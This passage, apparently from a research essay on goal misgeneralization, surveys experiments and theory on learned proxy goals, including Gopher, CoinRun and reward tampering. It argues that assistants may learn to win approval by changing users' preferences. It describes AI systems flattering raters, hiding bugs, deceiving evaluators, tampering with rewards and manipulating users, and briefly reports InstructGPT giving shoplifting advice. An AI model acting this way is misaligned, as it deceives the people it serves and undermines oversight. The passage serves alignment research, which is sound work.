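Shah and colleagues found another failure in a language model that had received no reward for the task. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt about a computer that evaluates expressions such as $j+o-6$. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns. In each example, the computer asked the user for the value of one unknown, then the other, and then gave the answer.

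Given new expressions with one or three unknowns, the model asked the right number of questions before answering. When there were no unknowns, it still asked a question. Given $6+2$, it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied that 6 was 6, it gave the answer 8. It also asked for the value of 8 in $9-8$ and of 2 in $-5+2$. Shah and colleagues tested 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns, so these were not isolated replies.

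The ten examples in the prompt each had two unknowns, so they fitted both "ask for whatever you need to know" and "ask the user something before you answer". The model's behaviour fitted the second. But the prompt also had an introduction, which described expressions with "zero or more unknown variables" and a computer that gives the value once all of them are known. The model followed the pattern in the examples even though the introduction stated the intended rule in plain English.

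Whether a habit of asking one question counts as a goal is debatable, for much the same reason as with the models that always chose A. Gopher also dates from 2021, so the case is poor evidence about how a current assistant would treat $6+2$. The case is useful as an analogue because the proxy is something the model does *to a user*. Gopher took up the user's time for no benefit, because every example had included an exchange with the user before the answer. But it gained nothing by asking, and the question did not change what the user believed or wanted.

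### Following a guide who is wrong

The most informative of these cases comes from a project that wasn't designed to demonstrate failures. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), by DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team, describes an agent built to learn from a demonstration on the spot. This is the sphere-visiting agent that got stuck when Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down. It has to get past obstacles to reach the spheres, and it gets 1 point for each one it enters in the right order and loses 1 for each mistake. The order changes between episodes, and with five spheres a random guess is right one time in twelve.

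The agent can follow a partner bot that knows the order and goes round the spheres, though the bot disappears and reappears at random during training. The agent's reward depends only on which spheres it enters itself, not on whether it follows the bot. A separate training signal trains it to keep track of where the bot is.

*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the work, describes how the skill develops in a small, empty world with four spheres. The agent first learns to follow the bot, then to remember the route after the bot has gone, and finally to manage without the bot by trying spheres and noting which ones give a reward. The team's best agent instead trained in worlds that became harder as it improved, which kept the bot useful. In the 2022 paper's demonstration, that agent could not solve the task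 without a bot.

The partner bot was always right during training, so "visit the spheres in the correct order" and "go where your partner goes" called for the same behaviour. The 2022 paper already contains signs of which one the agent had learned. When the bot switched to a wrong route halfway through an episode, the agent kept following it. When the bot demonstrated a wrong route and then vanished, the agent repeated that route by itself. The team correctly presented these runs as evidence that information passed from the bot to the agent.

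Shah and colleagues paired the same agent with an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere next. Over 100 trials with five spheres, the agent followed the anti-expert and scored far worse than a policy that acts at random. It steered past the obstacles well even as its score became more and more negative.

The agent could also see that it was losing points, because its most recent reward was one of its inputs. But its training was over, so losing points no longer changed its policy. Seeing a loss could help only if the agent had already learned to distrust its partner after one, and it had no chance to learn that because its partner in training was never wrong. An assistant may likewise read a user's complaint without changing what it is trying to do.

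Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires the agent to be capable of the intended task, but this agent apparently couldn't work out the order alone, a complication they don't discuss. A little tuning might have taught it to, since agents in the simple world did learn to experiment. Standing still would usually have scored 0 or 1, so even without finding the right order, the agent could have avoided most of its losses if it had stopped following.

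This case matters more than the others because nobody designed the training to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they built many of their examples to go wrong, so those examples are weak evidence of how often such failures happen. The Cultural General Intelligence Team was trying to make a good imitator. It took the obvious approach of training with a reliable partner, and the resulting agent followed unreliable partners too. Somebody still had to invent the anti-expert to expose the problem fully, and one case can't show how often it occurs, but this one shows that it can arise in ordinary research. As a remedy, the team suggested training with a wider range of partners so that the agent learns whom to copy.

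The case is useful as an analogue because it includes a second actor whose behaviour matters to the agent's success. However, the bot influences the agent, which never tries to influence it back. The closest equivalent in an assistant would be deferring to a mistaken user, which is also a problem but a different one from changing the user's mind.

### A question about shoplifting

Shah and colleagues present one more case as a possible example. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave detailed advice that included switching bar codes and bribing an employee, although OpenAI wanted it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. The original GPT-3 had responded to the same prompt with more questions of the same sort, such as how to get away with murder.

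Developers have long trained their assistants to refuse such requests, but the case is still instructive because it is the only one of these cases in which human judgments set the reward. Shah and colleagues speculate that most questions in training were harmless. If so, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" would have earned the same ratings, and the model could have learned the simpler goal.

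But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness during training. They may therefore have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal, which would make this specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralization. One of InstructGPT's developers told Shah and colleagues that, at a guess, some labellers had rated such answers well and others badly. Shah and colleagues leave the question open. The answer depends on how the labellers would have rated a polite refusal, whereas anyone can look up the reward in the coin and chest cases.

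## What decides which of two equally rewarded goals is learned

A reward depends only on what a policy does. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every training situation, policies that pursue them earn the same reward, and more training of the same kind won't separate them. Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity, and they prove that it can lead to goal misgeneralization in general, not just in their example of a model that checks code.

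Friedl and colleagues cite a proof by Richens and Everitt that any agent robustly capable in an environment must have learned how that environment works. In CoinRun, an agent that misjudges how far it can jump soon dies, and its reward falls. But the proof takes the agent's goal as given, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned the intended goal.

Something other than the reward must therefore determine which goal the agent learns. One possibility is inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to settle on one solution among several that fit the data equally well. The order of the training tasks may also matter, and so may chance, through the random starting weights and training levels.

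### Simpler goals and more frequent signals

Langosco and colleagues conjectured that agents learn a proxy more easily if it depends on simpler features than the intended goal, or on features that the network picks up more readily. They also conjectured that agents learn a proxy more easily if it is denser, meaning that they get signs of progress towards it more often. They compared this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. They tested neither conjecture directly and left open which proxies agents are most likely to learn.

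There is still very little evidence for the density conjecture. The agent that hoarded keys fits it, but those keys were also scarce in training and necessary for opening chests, and either fact could explain the hoarding instead. A proper test would vary how often the agent makes progress towards the proxy and keep everything else the same.

There is better evidence about simplicity. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, analysed an idealized learner that trades off performance against complexity. After $n$ training episodes, it favours the policy with the lowest value of roughly

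$$nG+\lambda\log n.$$

Here $G$ is the policy's regret, the amount by which its average reward falls short of the best possible, and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. A policy counts as simple if many different settings of the network's weights perform about equally well. Because $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, the formula can favour a simple policy with some regret early on and a better, more complex one later. But if two policies have the same regret, the first term is equal for both, and the formula favours the simpler one however long training lasts.

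Elliott and colleagues compared this theory with real training in a simplified version of the cheese game, an open 11-by-11 grid. In their main experiment, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of training episodes and in a random place in the others. At first the mouse moved up or left at random. Then it learned to head for the corner, picking up the cheese if it lay on a shortest path there, and finally it learned to go straight to the cheese. The complexity estimates for these three stages, averaged across 25 agents, were about 28, 126 and 329. If training had stopped at the second stage, the mouse would have misgeneralized.

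The corner policy earned less reward than the cheese policy in this experiment, so the result shows that the mice learned the simpler goal first, but not that they would favor it if both goals earned equal reward. Elliott and colleagues also chose settings in which the stages were especially common, and with some other settings the mice skipped the corner stage. The exact relationship between the idealized learner and real training is still unknown.

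The theory is also hard to use for predictions, because the complexity estimates came from networks that had already learned the policies in question. Nobody can simply look up whether "be helpful" or "get high ratings" is simpler for a particular language model. Elliott and colleagues suggest one way simplicity could favour influence. If gaining resources or control helps in many different environments, a general habit of doing so might be simpler than a separate policy for each one, and training might favour the habit even if it earned somewhat less reward. This is speculation, as their mice had nothing to gain control over.

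### Training on one goal after another

Jason Brown and Edward Young studied the effects of training order in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to find an object in small mazes. The object was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring, which made 12 possible goals. Twelve agents trained on a single goal, and 96 trained on one goal and then another. For their predictive work, Brown and Young brought the total to 298 by adding agents that had trained with a distractor, a second object that didn't affect the reward.

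They then gave each agent a choice between two objects. The test objects included a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 mazes with each pair. Training had never rewarded the agent for choosing one object in a pair over the other, except where a distractor had been present.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a rating for each agent, similar to a chess rating. The ratings correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This suggests that an agent's preferences form a reasonably stable ranking. But because the ratings came from the agent's own choices, the result doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the ranking from the agent's training.

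Shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. For example, an agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects. But there were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another colour still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though the second stage had rewarded neither. When the two goals shared a feature, learning the first could partly prevent the agent from learning the second. Agents trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but they valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

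Brown and Young built a model of the learning process to predict these preferences from training alone. It replaces a network's 4.8 million parameters with ten adjustable numbers, which it uses to calculate a value for each colour and shape. An object's value is the sum of its colour's value and its shape's value, and the simulated agent is more likely to go to an object with a higher value. The model simulates training by repeatedly changing the ten numbers in whatever direction makes the agent more likely to reach its training goal. If there is a second stage of training, the model continues from the values that the first stage produced. It uses the final values to predict the agent's choice between any two objects.

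A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this produces persistence and blocking. In it, every feature's value starts at 0 and is learned at the same speed, and training stops changing the values once the goal object is worth 1.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
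| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

After training on the red diamond, red is worth 0.5, so a red cross starts halfway to its target. Red and cross share the remaining 0.5 equally, which leaves cross with 0.25. Diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. Reversing the order swaps the values of diamond and cross. If the goals shared no feature, the order would make no difference in this example, and Brown and Young saw no strong order effect in such cases either.

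In the real model, agents learn different features at different speeds, and training on one feature can change the value of another. Brown and Young fitted the 57 settings that govern this to the observed choices of all 298 agents, using the same settings for every agent. The model predicted the preferred object correctly in 87.71% of clear cases when they scored it on all three outcomes, including reaching neither object, and in 79.03% when they scored only the choice between the two objects. These figures come from the same agents used for fitting, but the model's error hardly rose when they held out a quarter of the training sequences. A version fitted only to agents with one training goal also predicted the choices of agents with two training goals far better than guessing.

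Brown and Young also tried a version that ignored the order of the stages, and it was correct almost as often, at 87.10% on the three-outcome measure. A version that used only the last stage was correct 77.28% of the time. So the early goals mattered a good deal, but their exact position usually made little difference.

### When colour beats shape

In Langosco and colleagues' earlier maze experiment, agents trained on a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so colour appeared to count for more than shape. Brown and Young found the opposite and attribute it to convolutional networks, the standard type for images, which other researchers have found to favour shape. But Langosco and colleagues' agents also used convolutional networks, so that can't be the whole explanation.

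The images were also different. Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced part of the original colour preference to the two colour channels that make up yellow. In Brown and Young's mazes, red, blue and green each used a single channel. The background also affected which feature Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents learned to use, even though it had nothing to do with the reward. The agents treated red and green lines quite differently in mazes with textured backgrounds, but much more alike on plain black.

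Chance is harder to rule out in Brown and Young's results because they trained each agent with only one random seed, and the seed alone can change an agent's preference. They argue that their many similar training sequences serve much the same purpose as extra seeds. This is reasonable for the average patterns but less so for individual agents.

It therefore seems possible to predict which goal an agent will learn, but only after measuring how similar agents learn. Researchers can't safely assume that colour will beat shape, or the reverse, for a new network and a new set of images. To make a comparable prediction about an assistant, they would need to know how readily that kind of model learns what raters like compared with what helps people. Brown and Young had hundreds of agents from which to estimate how readily colours are learned compared with shapes.

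### One network with several goals

An agent may also learn both goals. Mini and colleagues studied a network that controlled a mouse in mazes. The mouse went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others, and features of the maze partly predicted which. The researchers concluded that the network pursued several goals depending on the context.

They also found that they could adjust the two tendencies separately. They recorded the network's internal activity in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activity while the mouse was choosing its route. This made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar "top-right vector", which they calculated by changing the upper right of the maze, made the mouse more likely to head for that corner. They were surprised that both effects appeared when they made the two changes at once.

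The controls weren't symmetrical, however. Adding the cheese difference did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector did not make it avoid the corner. The researchers also later backed away from describing the goals as a neat pair. This all suggests a collection of overlapping tendencies rather than two separate goals. Still, the same policy did pursue different goals in different situations. An assistant might similarly be helpful in most conversations and seek approval in a few, so good behaviour in one setting would be limited evidence about another.

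### Finding the situations that separate the goals

If developers can find situations that distinguish the two goals and reward the right behaviour in them, they don't have to leave the choice to inductive bias and chance. Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues set out the theory in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In their definition, a level distinguishes the goals if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than a set amount, $C$, short of the best possible score on the intended goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal.

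Ordinary training maximizes the average score, so a policy can score well despite failing in the levels that distinguish the two goals, if those levels are rare. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels distinguish the goals. A policy that fails completely in those levels but is optimal in the rest loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once a policy is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it can stop with this one.

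Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training, $\beta$ their share in deployment, and $\varepsilon$ the shortfall allowed in training. The first theorem states that if $\alpha\leq\varepsilon$, some policy that passes training will pursue the proxy perfectly in deployment and fall more than $\beta C$ short on the intended goal. It does not show that training will find such a policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately left inductive bias out of the theory.

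Their alternative, minimax expected regret, is the principle behind the adversary in their maze experiments. It selects the policy that does best against an adversary that can choose any mixture of levels, so a good average can no longer hide failure in rare levels. By the second theorem, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best result against this adversary is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score on the intended goal, for any mixture of levels in deployment. This holds because the adversary could have chosen that same mixture.

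In the researchers' experiments, the strongest adversary prevented the failure in all three games even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, whereas ordinary training needed between one in 100 and one in 10. The adversary's success depended on knowing the best possible scores, as the keys-and-chests game showed. Running ordinary training for longer helped only slightly in the one game where the researchers tried it.

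The guarantee also requires that the adversary can reach levels that distinguish the two goals and that the reward is correct there. When one of the goals is to influence an evaluator, training with a fixed evaluator gives the adversary no such levels to find. But if the evaluator's standards can slip, its ratings may no longer be a correct reward.

In a 2023 CoinRun experiment, Armstrong and colleagues separated the two goals without any reward in the new situations. The only human input to their algorithm, ACE, was a choice between two images, one typical of each candidate reward. They also tested a "prudent" agent that maximized the average of the two candidate rewards without the human choice. It reached the coin in 65.42% of levels, about halfway between the standard agent and the agent that used the human choice. Knowing the two possible goals therefore helped even without knowing which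 one was intended. ACE is proprietary, so it is hard for others to check how it found the two candidates.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) let a standard CoinRun agent ask for help from an expert that had trained on levels with moved coins. When the agent was unsure of its next move, the expert chose for it. This improved the agent's results, but the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better. A more elaborate method, which looked for unusual patterns in the agent's internal activity, did about as well as random asking.

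Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's network did not represent the coin at all. To investigate, they trained two helper policies on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. One received the game image, and it called for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the standard agent's internal features. It called for help 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and it seemed to respond to ledges rather than to the coin.

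This evidence is indirect, but it fits the simplicity conjecture. The coin was always beside the end wall in training, so the agent had no need to detect it separately. In Mini and colleagues' main experiment, the cheese's position varied within the corner region, so the mouse did need to detect it, and its network tracked it. The result also makes it less certain that the CoinRun agent was capable of the intended task, which Shah and colleagues' definition requires, because the extra training in the ACE experiment might have taught it to see the coin. If Trinh and colleagues are right, the agent could not have asked for help at the right moment, because it couldn't detect the one object that showed its goal was wrong.

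## What it means that a policy could never shape its evaluator

The coin agent's training lacked levels in which the coin lay away from the wall. It is less clear what an assistant's training lacked if the assistant "could never shape its evaluator". The phrase could mean that nothing the assistant did could change the evaluator's standards. It could also mean that the assistant could change them, but the developers calculated its reward in a way that excluded the change. Or the assistant could have changed them and earned more reward, but its episodes were too short or it never happened to try. The difference matters for predicting the policy's later behavior, because some of these kinds of training give the policy feedback about influence and others give it none.

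### Paths from an answer to a reward

Causal influence diagrams make the differences easier to see. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses squares for an agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it should maximize and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it decides.

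In a diagram of the running coach, the coach's advice in the first week would be a square and the runner's rating in the second week a diamond. One path from the advice to the rating goes through the runner's fitness. Another goes through the runner's target, because the advice can change the target and an easier target leads to a better rating.

An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path of solid arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. The coach would therefore have no incentive to change the runner's target if its advice couldn't affect the target, or if the target didn't affect the rating.

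Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use a formal version of this idea. An agent has an incentive to control $X$ if, for every optimal policy, some alternative action $a$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_{X_a}\mid o\right]\neq\mathbb{E}\left[U\mid o\right].$$

Here $o$ is what the agent observes and $U$ is its total reward. $U_{X_a}$ is the total reward if $X$ alone took the value it would have had under action $a$, while everything else followed from the action the agent really took.

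Everitt and colleagues point out that a diagram can show that an incentive is absent but not that one is present, because an arrow means only that one thing *can* depend on another. The runner's ratings, for example, might not depend on the target at all.

### No path, an ignored path and an unused path

In fixed-evaluator training, there is no path through the evaluator's standards, so the policy never gains or loses reward by changing them.

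Developers can also leave the path in place but calculate the reward as if it weren't there. Farquhar and colleagues propose this for what they call delicate parts of the world, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. Their main example is a user's preferences. Few developers would want to specify which preferences people ought to have. Leaving preferences out of the reward formula doesn't protect them, because a system rewarded for clicks can still get more clicks by changing what people like.

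One solution is a path-specific objective, which scores each action as though the delicate part of the world had developed as it would under some default behaviour. Developers can estimate that default course by simulating a policy they trust, applying a rule for how preferences usually change, or holding preferences at their current value.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point. A short route would earn 10, but someone is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes this person into a river and collects the 10 points. Under the path-specific objective, the calculation treats the person as still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and the best policy is to take the long route.

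This kind of training can teach a policy something that fixed-evaluator training can't. The agent could push the person, but trying to do so scored lower than taking the long route. It therefore got feedback in a situation where the intended goal and the goal of reaching the ice cream by any means favour different actions. However, it is difficult to work out what would have happened under the default behaviour. Over more than one time step, developers can't determine this from experiments alone and need a simulation or further assumptions.

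Finally, the path may exist and count towards the reward, but training may never use it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives an example. At each step, a system can either show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially values doing nothing at 10 and conspiracy theories at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values them at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If Bob rates each step by the views he holds when it begins, the totals are as follows:

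| Steps in the episode | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |

Influencing Bob yields a net gain only if the episode lasts at least three steps. A two-step episode already has the path and, in the formal sense, an incentive, because the system would earn 110 if Bob changed his views on his own after the first step. But the system would lose more than it gained by changing them itself, so a policy trained on two-step episodes would learn to leave Bob alone, for a reason that no longer holds in longer conversations.

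The paper also proves a more general result for simple settings in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the person's long-run ratings after the change are higher than any the system could get without it, the best policy in long enough episodes is to influence the person.

But shorter episodes aren't always safer. Training that optimizes only one step ahead encourages clickbait, because the click comes immediately and the user's loss of trust comes later. According to the paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

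A policy may also have had enough time to benefit from influencing its evaluator but never tried it. Such a policy has learned nothing about the results, much like the agents in Monster Gridworld that had hardly ever seen the grid without monsters. More training of the same kind could lead it to try influence and learn the results, but would make no difference to a policy that had no way to influence its evaluator.

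### Influence without an incentive

An incentive is only one way for a system to end up changing people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* therefore defines influence by comparing a policy with one that does nothing. Let $\theta_t$ be a person's state of mind at step $t$, including anything that affects how the person evaluates the system. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if

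$$P(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)\neq P(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\mathrm{noop}}),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $\pi_{\mathrm{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. In the paper's terms, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person.

This definition is broader than the path-based test because it includes side effects. In the paper's example, an objective rewards a system only for acting randomly. If random actions happen to change people's preferences, then by this definition the objective creates an incentive for influence, even though the preferences don't affect the reward.

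Farquhar and colleagues found that such side effects can be substantial in a simulated recommender system. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article, and the system earned a point for each click. Users who clicked became more likely to return. They also became more interested in whatever topics they saw, whether or not the system gained from it.

With ordinary training, the recommender gradually encouraged predictable users to visit more often and to develop even more predictable tastes. Path-specific objectives slowed but didn't stop the change in tastes, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even a system that recommended articles at random caused some drift. An accurate recommender causes more because it keeps showing people the topics they already like.

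These results are averages over 100 runs, but the researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the results provide little evidence about how fast real tastes change. They do show that removing an incentive to change people may not prevent the change. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if people's preferences are also stable, which Farquhar and colleagues use to mean that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet.

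They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many directions. But they also say that stability is hard to prove and would fail if, for example, the content a user found most interesting also radicalized them.

The comparison with doing nothing is awkward for an assistant because, if doing nothing means not answering, almost any informative answer changes what the user believes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* leaves open whether a change of belief should count as a change in the person's preferences.

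The definition also doesn't imply that influence is bad. The numbers in Bob's example apply equally to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer is deciding whether to nudge her to exercise. She objects to the nudge beforehand and is glad of it afterwards. Many people would approve of influencing Diana but not Bob, although the two cases are mathematically identical.

### Three plans for one user

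Suppose a user rates plan X at 8 and plan Y at 5. In training, nothing the assistant says can change these ratings. A policy that seeks approval and a policy that aims to serve the user's current preferences both recommend X.

After release, the assistant can persuade the user to prefer Y, which the user will then rate at 10. The approval policy does this because 10 is more than the 8 the user gives X. The other policy scores Y at 5, using the user's current preferences, and so recommends X. A path-specific objective that holds the user's preferences at their current value would make the same comparison.

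The approval policy doesn't value influence for its own sake. If the user would rate Y at only 7 after the persuasion, the policy would recommend X without trying to change the user's tastes.

In a second case, the assistant must choose between X and a new plan, W, which the user rates at 7. The user still rates X at 8, but X now shifts the user's tastes as a side effect, and W does not. A policy that serves present preferences and is indifferent to influence recommends X, which has the higher rating. A policy that is averse to influence recommends W if it penalizes the shift by more than one point.

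| Policy | Training: X (8) or Y (5) | User can be talked round to Y (then 10) | X (8) shifts tastes, W (7) doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the highest rating by any means | X | Persuades the user, then Y | X |
| Serves present preferences, indifferent to influence | X | X | X |
| Serves present preferences, averse to influence | X | X | W |

All three policies behave identically in training. Giving them a chance to persuade the user identifies the approval policy, but it doesn't distinguish the indifferent policy from the averse one. An assistant that passes up a chance to manipulate someone may therefore still change that person's tastes whenever a slightly better answer has that side effect. The approval policy recommends X over W only if the shift in tastes doesn't reduce its later ratings.

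Farquhar and colleagues make the same distinction. Their method produces an agent that doesn't intend to affect the delicate part of the world, which is different from one that tries not to affect it. When they made the ice-cream agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident and then took the short route, since the way was clear. Similarly, if a friend had already persuaded the user to prefer Y, a policy that was indifferent to influence and served present preferences would recommend Y.

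Serving someone's present preferences can also change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to pursue poetry, but once he is living as a poet, he dislikes it and no longer wants it.

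Aversion avoids such changes, but it can be too restrictive. Under a strict version described in the paper, a system must let people's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. In most of the paper's examples, the only optimal policy under this rule was to do nothing.

### Misleading a rater or changing a rater's standards

An assistant can get an undeserved high rating without changing anyone's standards. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with a reward function from tampering with its inputs. In their main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, gaining reward for each diamond in a goal area and losing reward for each rock. It could tamper with the function by changing the rule to reward rocks too, or by interfering with the feedback meant to correct the rule. It could tamper with the inputs by giving the unchanged rule false information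 about what is in the goal area.

A coding assistant can similarly hide a bug from the engineer who rates its code, or convince the engineer that such bugs don't matter. Both improve the rating of that piece of code, but convincing the engineer also improves the ratings of later code with the same fault, so it shapes the evaluator.

Training with a fixed evaluator prevents a policy from changing the evaluator's standards, but it doesn't prevent the policy from hiding a bug, and may even reward it for hiding things. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* warns that RLHF can lead a model to win annotators over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or withholding information. An assistant could therefore finish training with plenty of practice at flattery without ever having changed anyone's standards. If it later changed a user's standards, the cause might be a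 habit of flattery that the ratings had wrongly rewarded, rather than a misgeneralized goal.

The evaluator and the user may also be different people. The paper notes that when annotators rate conversations they took no part in, the direct incentive is to influence the annotators rather than the person in the conversation. After release, an ordinary user may have no effect on any reward. Even the goal "get high ratings" is therefore ambiguous. If annotators play the part of users in training, pleasing the rater and pleasing the user are the same. After release they may differ, and a policy that aims only to please raters would have little incentive to change the tastes of a user who gives no ratings.

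Ordinary assistant training comes close to fixed-evaluator training when the reward model is frozen and each episode is a single prompt and answer. Training with an AI evaluator that judges every answer by the same written principles also comes close, since the evaluator has no memory of earlier answers.

Long conversations weaken the approximation. A person who rates an hour-long conversation with an assistant after it ends uses standards that the conversation may have changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* argues that standard RLHF resembles this retrospective rating. If Bob gave his rating only after seeing the conspiracy theories, influencing him would score higher after a single step, by 100 points to 10.

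A policy can also influence its evaluator across rounds of training, even if the evaluator is fixed within each round. Developers release a model, collect new ratings, fit a new reward model and train again. If the earlier model has changed the annotators' standards, the new reward model will learn the changed standards.

The same paper proves that retraining can make a seemingly short-sighted system far-sighted. Its example is a recommender like YouTube's in 2016, which chose each video by predicting how long the user's whole session would last. The system selects only the next video, but the session's length also depends on its later recommendations. If the developers repeatedly deploy the system, record the sessions and update the predictions, each round improves the policy for the whole session. With accurate enough predictions, the system ends up with the same policy as one trained to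 plan ahead. In practice, inaccurate predictions and changing users could prevent this.

The result applies less directly to assistants. The recommender becomes far-sighted because its target, session length, covers many steps. If annotators rate one answer at a time, retraining doesn't by itself reward an answer for its effect on later ratings, though the annotators' standards could still drift as a side effect. The risk is greater if developers train on ratings of whole conversations or on whether users come back.

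These arguments are theoretical and don't show that the annotators' standards have shifted. Everitt and colleagues also model agents that learn while they act in the environment where their rewards are calculated. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form to systems trained in one environment and deployed in another, but leave the details to future work. Ordinary assistant training is therefore best seen as an approximation to fixed-evaluator training. The approximation gets worse as developers train on longer conversations and as their training targets depend more on users' later behaviour.

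### What the impossibility theorem requires

The general result that Friedl and colleagues published in June 2026 applies to plans X and Y. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of situations available in training. Training is ambiguous between two goals, $U$ and $\tilde U$, if they have the same optimal policies in every situation in $\mathcal{S}$. $\tilde U$ diverges substantially from $U$ if, in some possible situation, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde U$ does very badly under $U$.

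If training is ambiguous between two such goals, and the training method may produce any agent that behaves optimally throughout $\mathcal{S}$, then the method may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new situations. Because training is ambiguous, an agent that is optimal for $\tilde U$ everywhere is also optimal for $U$ in every training situation, so the method may produce it. This agent does very badly on $U$ in the situation where the goals diverge.

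For plans X and Y, let $U$ be the goal of serving the user's present preferences and $\tilde U$ the goal of getting the highest rating. Both goals lead to X in training, but they diverge once the assistant can persuade the user to prefer Y. The theory covers this change because its definition of a shift allows a variable to gain new causes, so an arrow from the assistant's answer to the user's tastes can be absent in training and present after release. How badly the approval policy then does depends on how much it matters that the user gets a plan worth 5 instead of 8.

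The theorem about the code-checking model is a special case of the more general result, in which $U$ is giving the correct answer and $\tilde U$ is giving the answer the evaluator believes. It requires that the reward depend on the evaluator's best guess, and that this guess be right throughout training but wrong in some other situation. The agent in this theorem only predicts verdicts, so the argument for taking influence seriously depends on the general result.

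Both results also require the training method to be indifferent between agents that behave optimally in training, and they depend mostly on this condition. Friedl and colleagues define a method as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The results therefore depend partly on what developers don't know. Real training methods have inductive biases, as the experiments with coloured shapes showed, and developers who understood those biases well enough might be able to rule out the bad agent. The results also cover only training based on an agent's behaviour, so they don't rule out methods that give feedback on what happens inside the model.

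Friedl and colleagues reach a firmer conclusion about evaluators who make mistakes during training. If a policy can learn to predict those mistakes, then every agent that behaves optimally in training simulates the evaluator and is dishonest when its own best guess differs from the evaluator's. This would be specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralization, because the feedback itself was wrong. The theorem assumes that an answer affects nothing that in turn affects the reward, so the policy cannot gain reward by changing the evaluator's standards. Preventing a policy from influencing its evaluator therefore does not prevent this kind of dishonesty.

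## The argument from these cases to influence over users, premise by premise

In every CoinRun training level, the coin was next to the end wall, so an agent that ran right earned as much reward as one that aimed for the coin. The argument by analogy compares the coin's position to an evaluator's standards. As long as those standards stay fixed, an assistant that aims for high ratings can earn as much reward as one that aims to serve people's present preferences. Moving the coin corresponds to the assistant first becoming able to change the standards.

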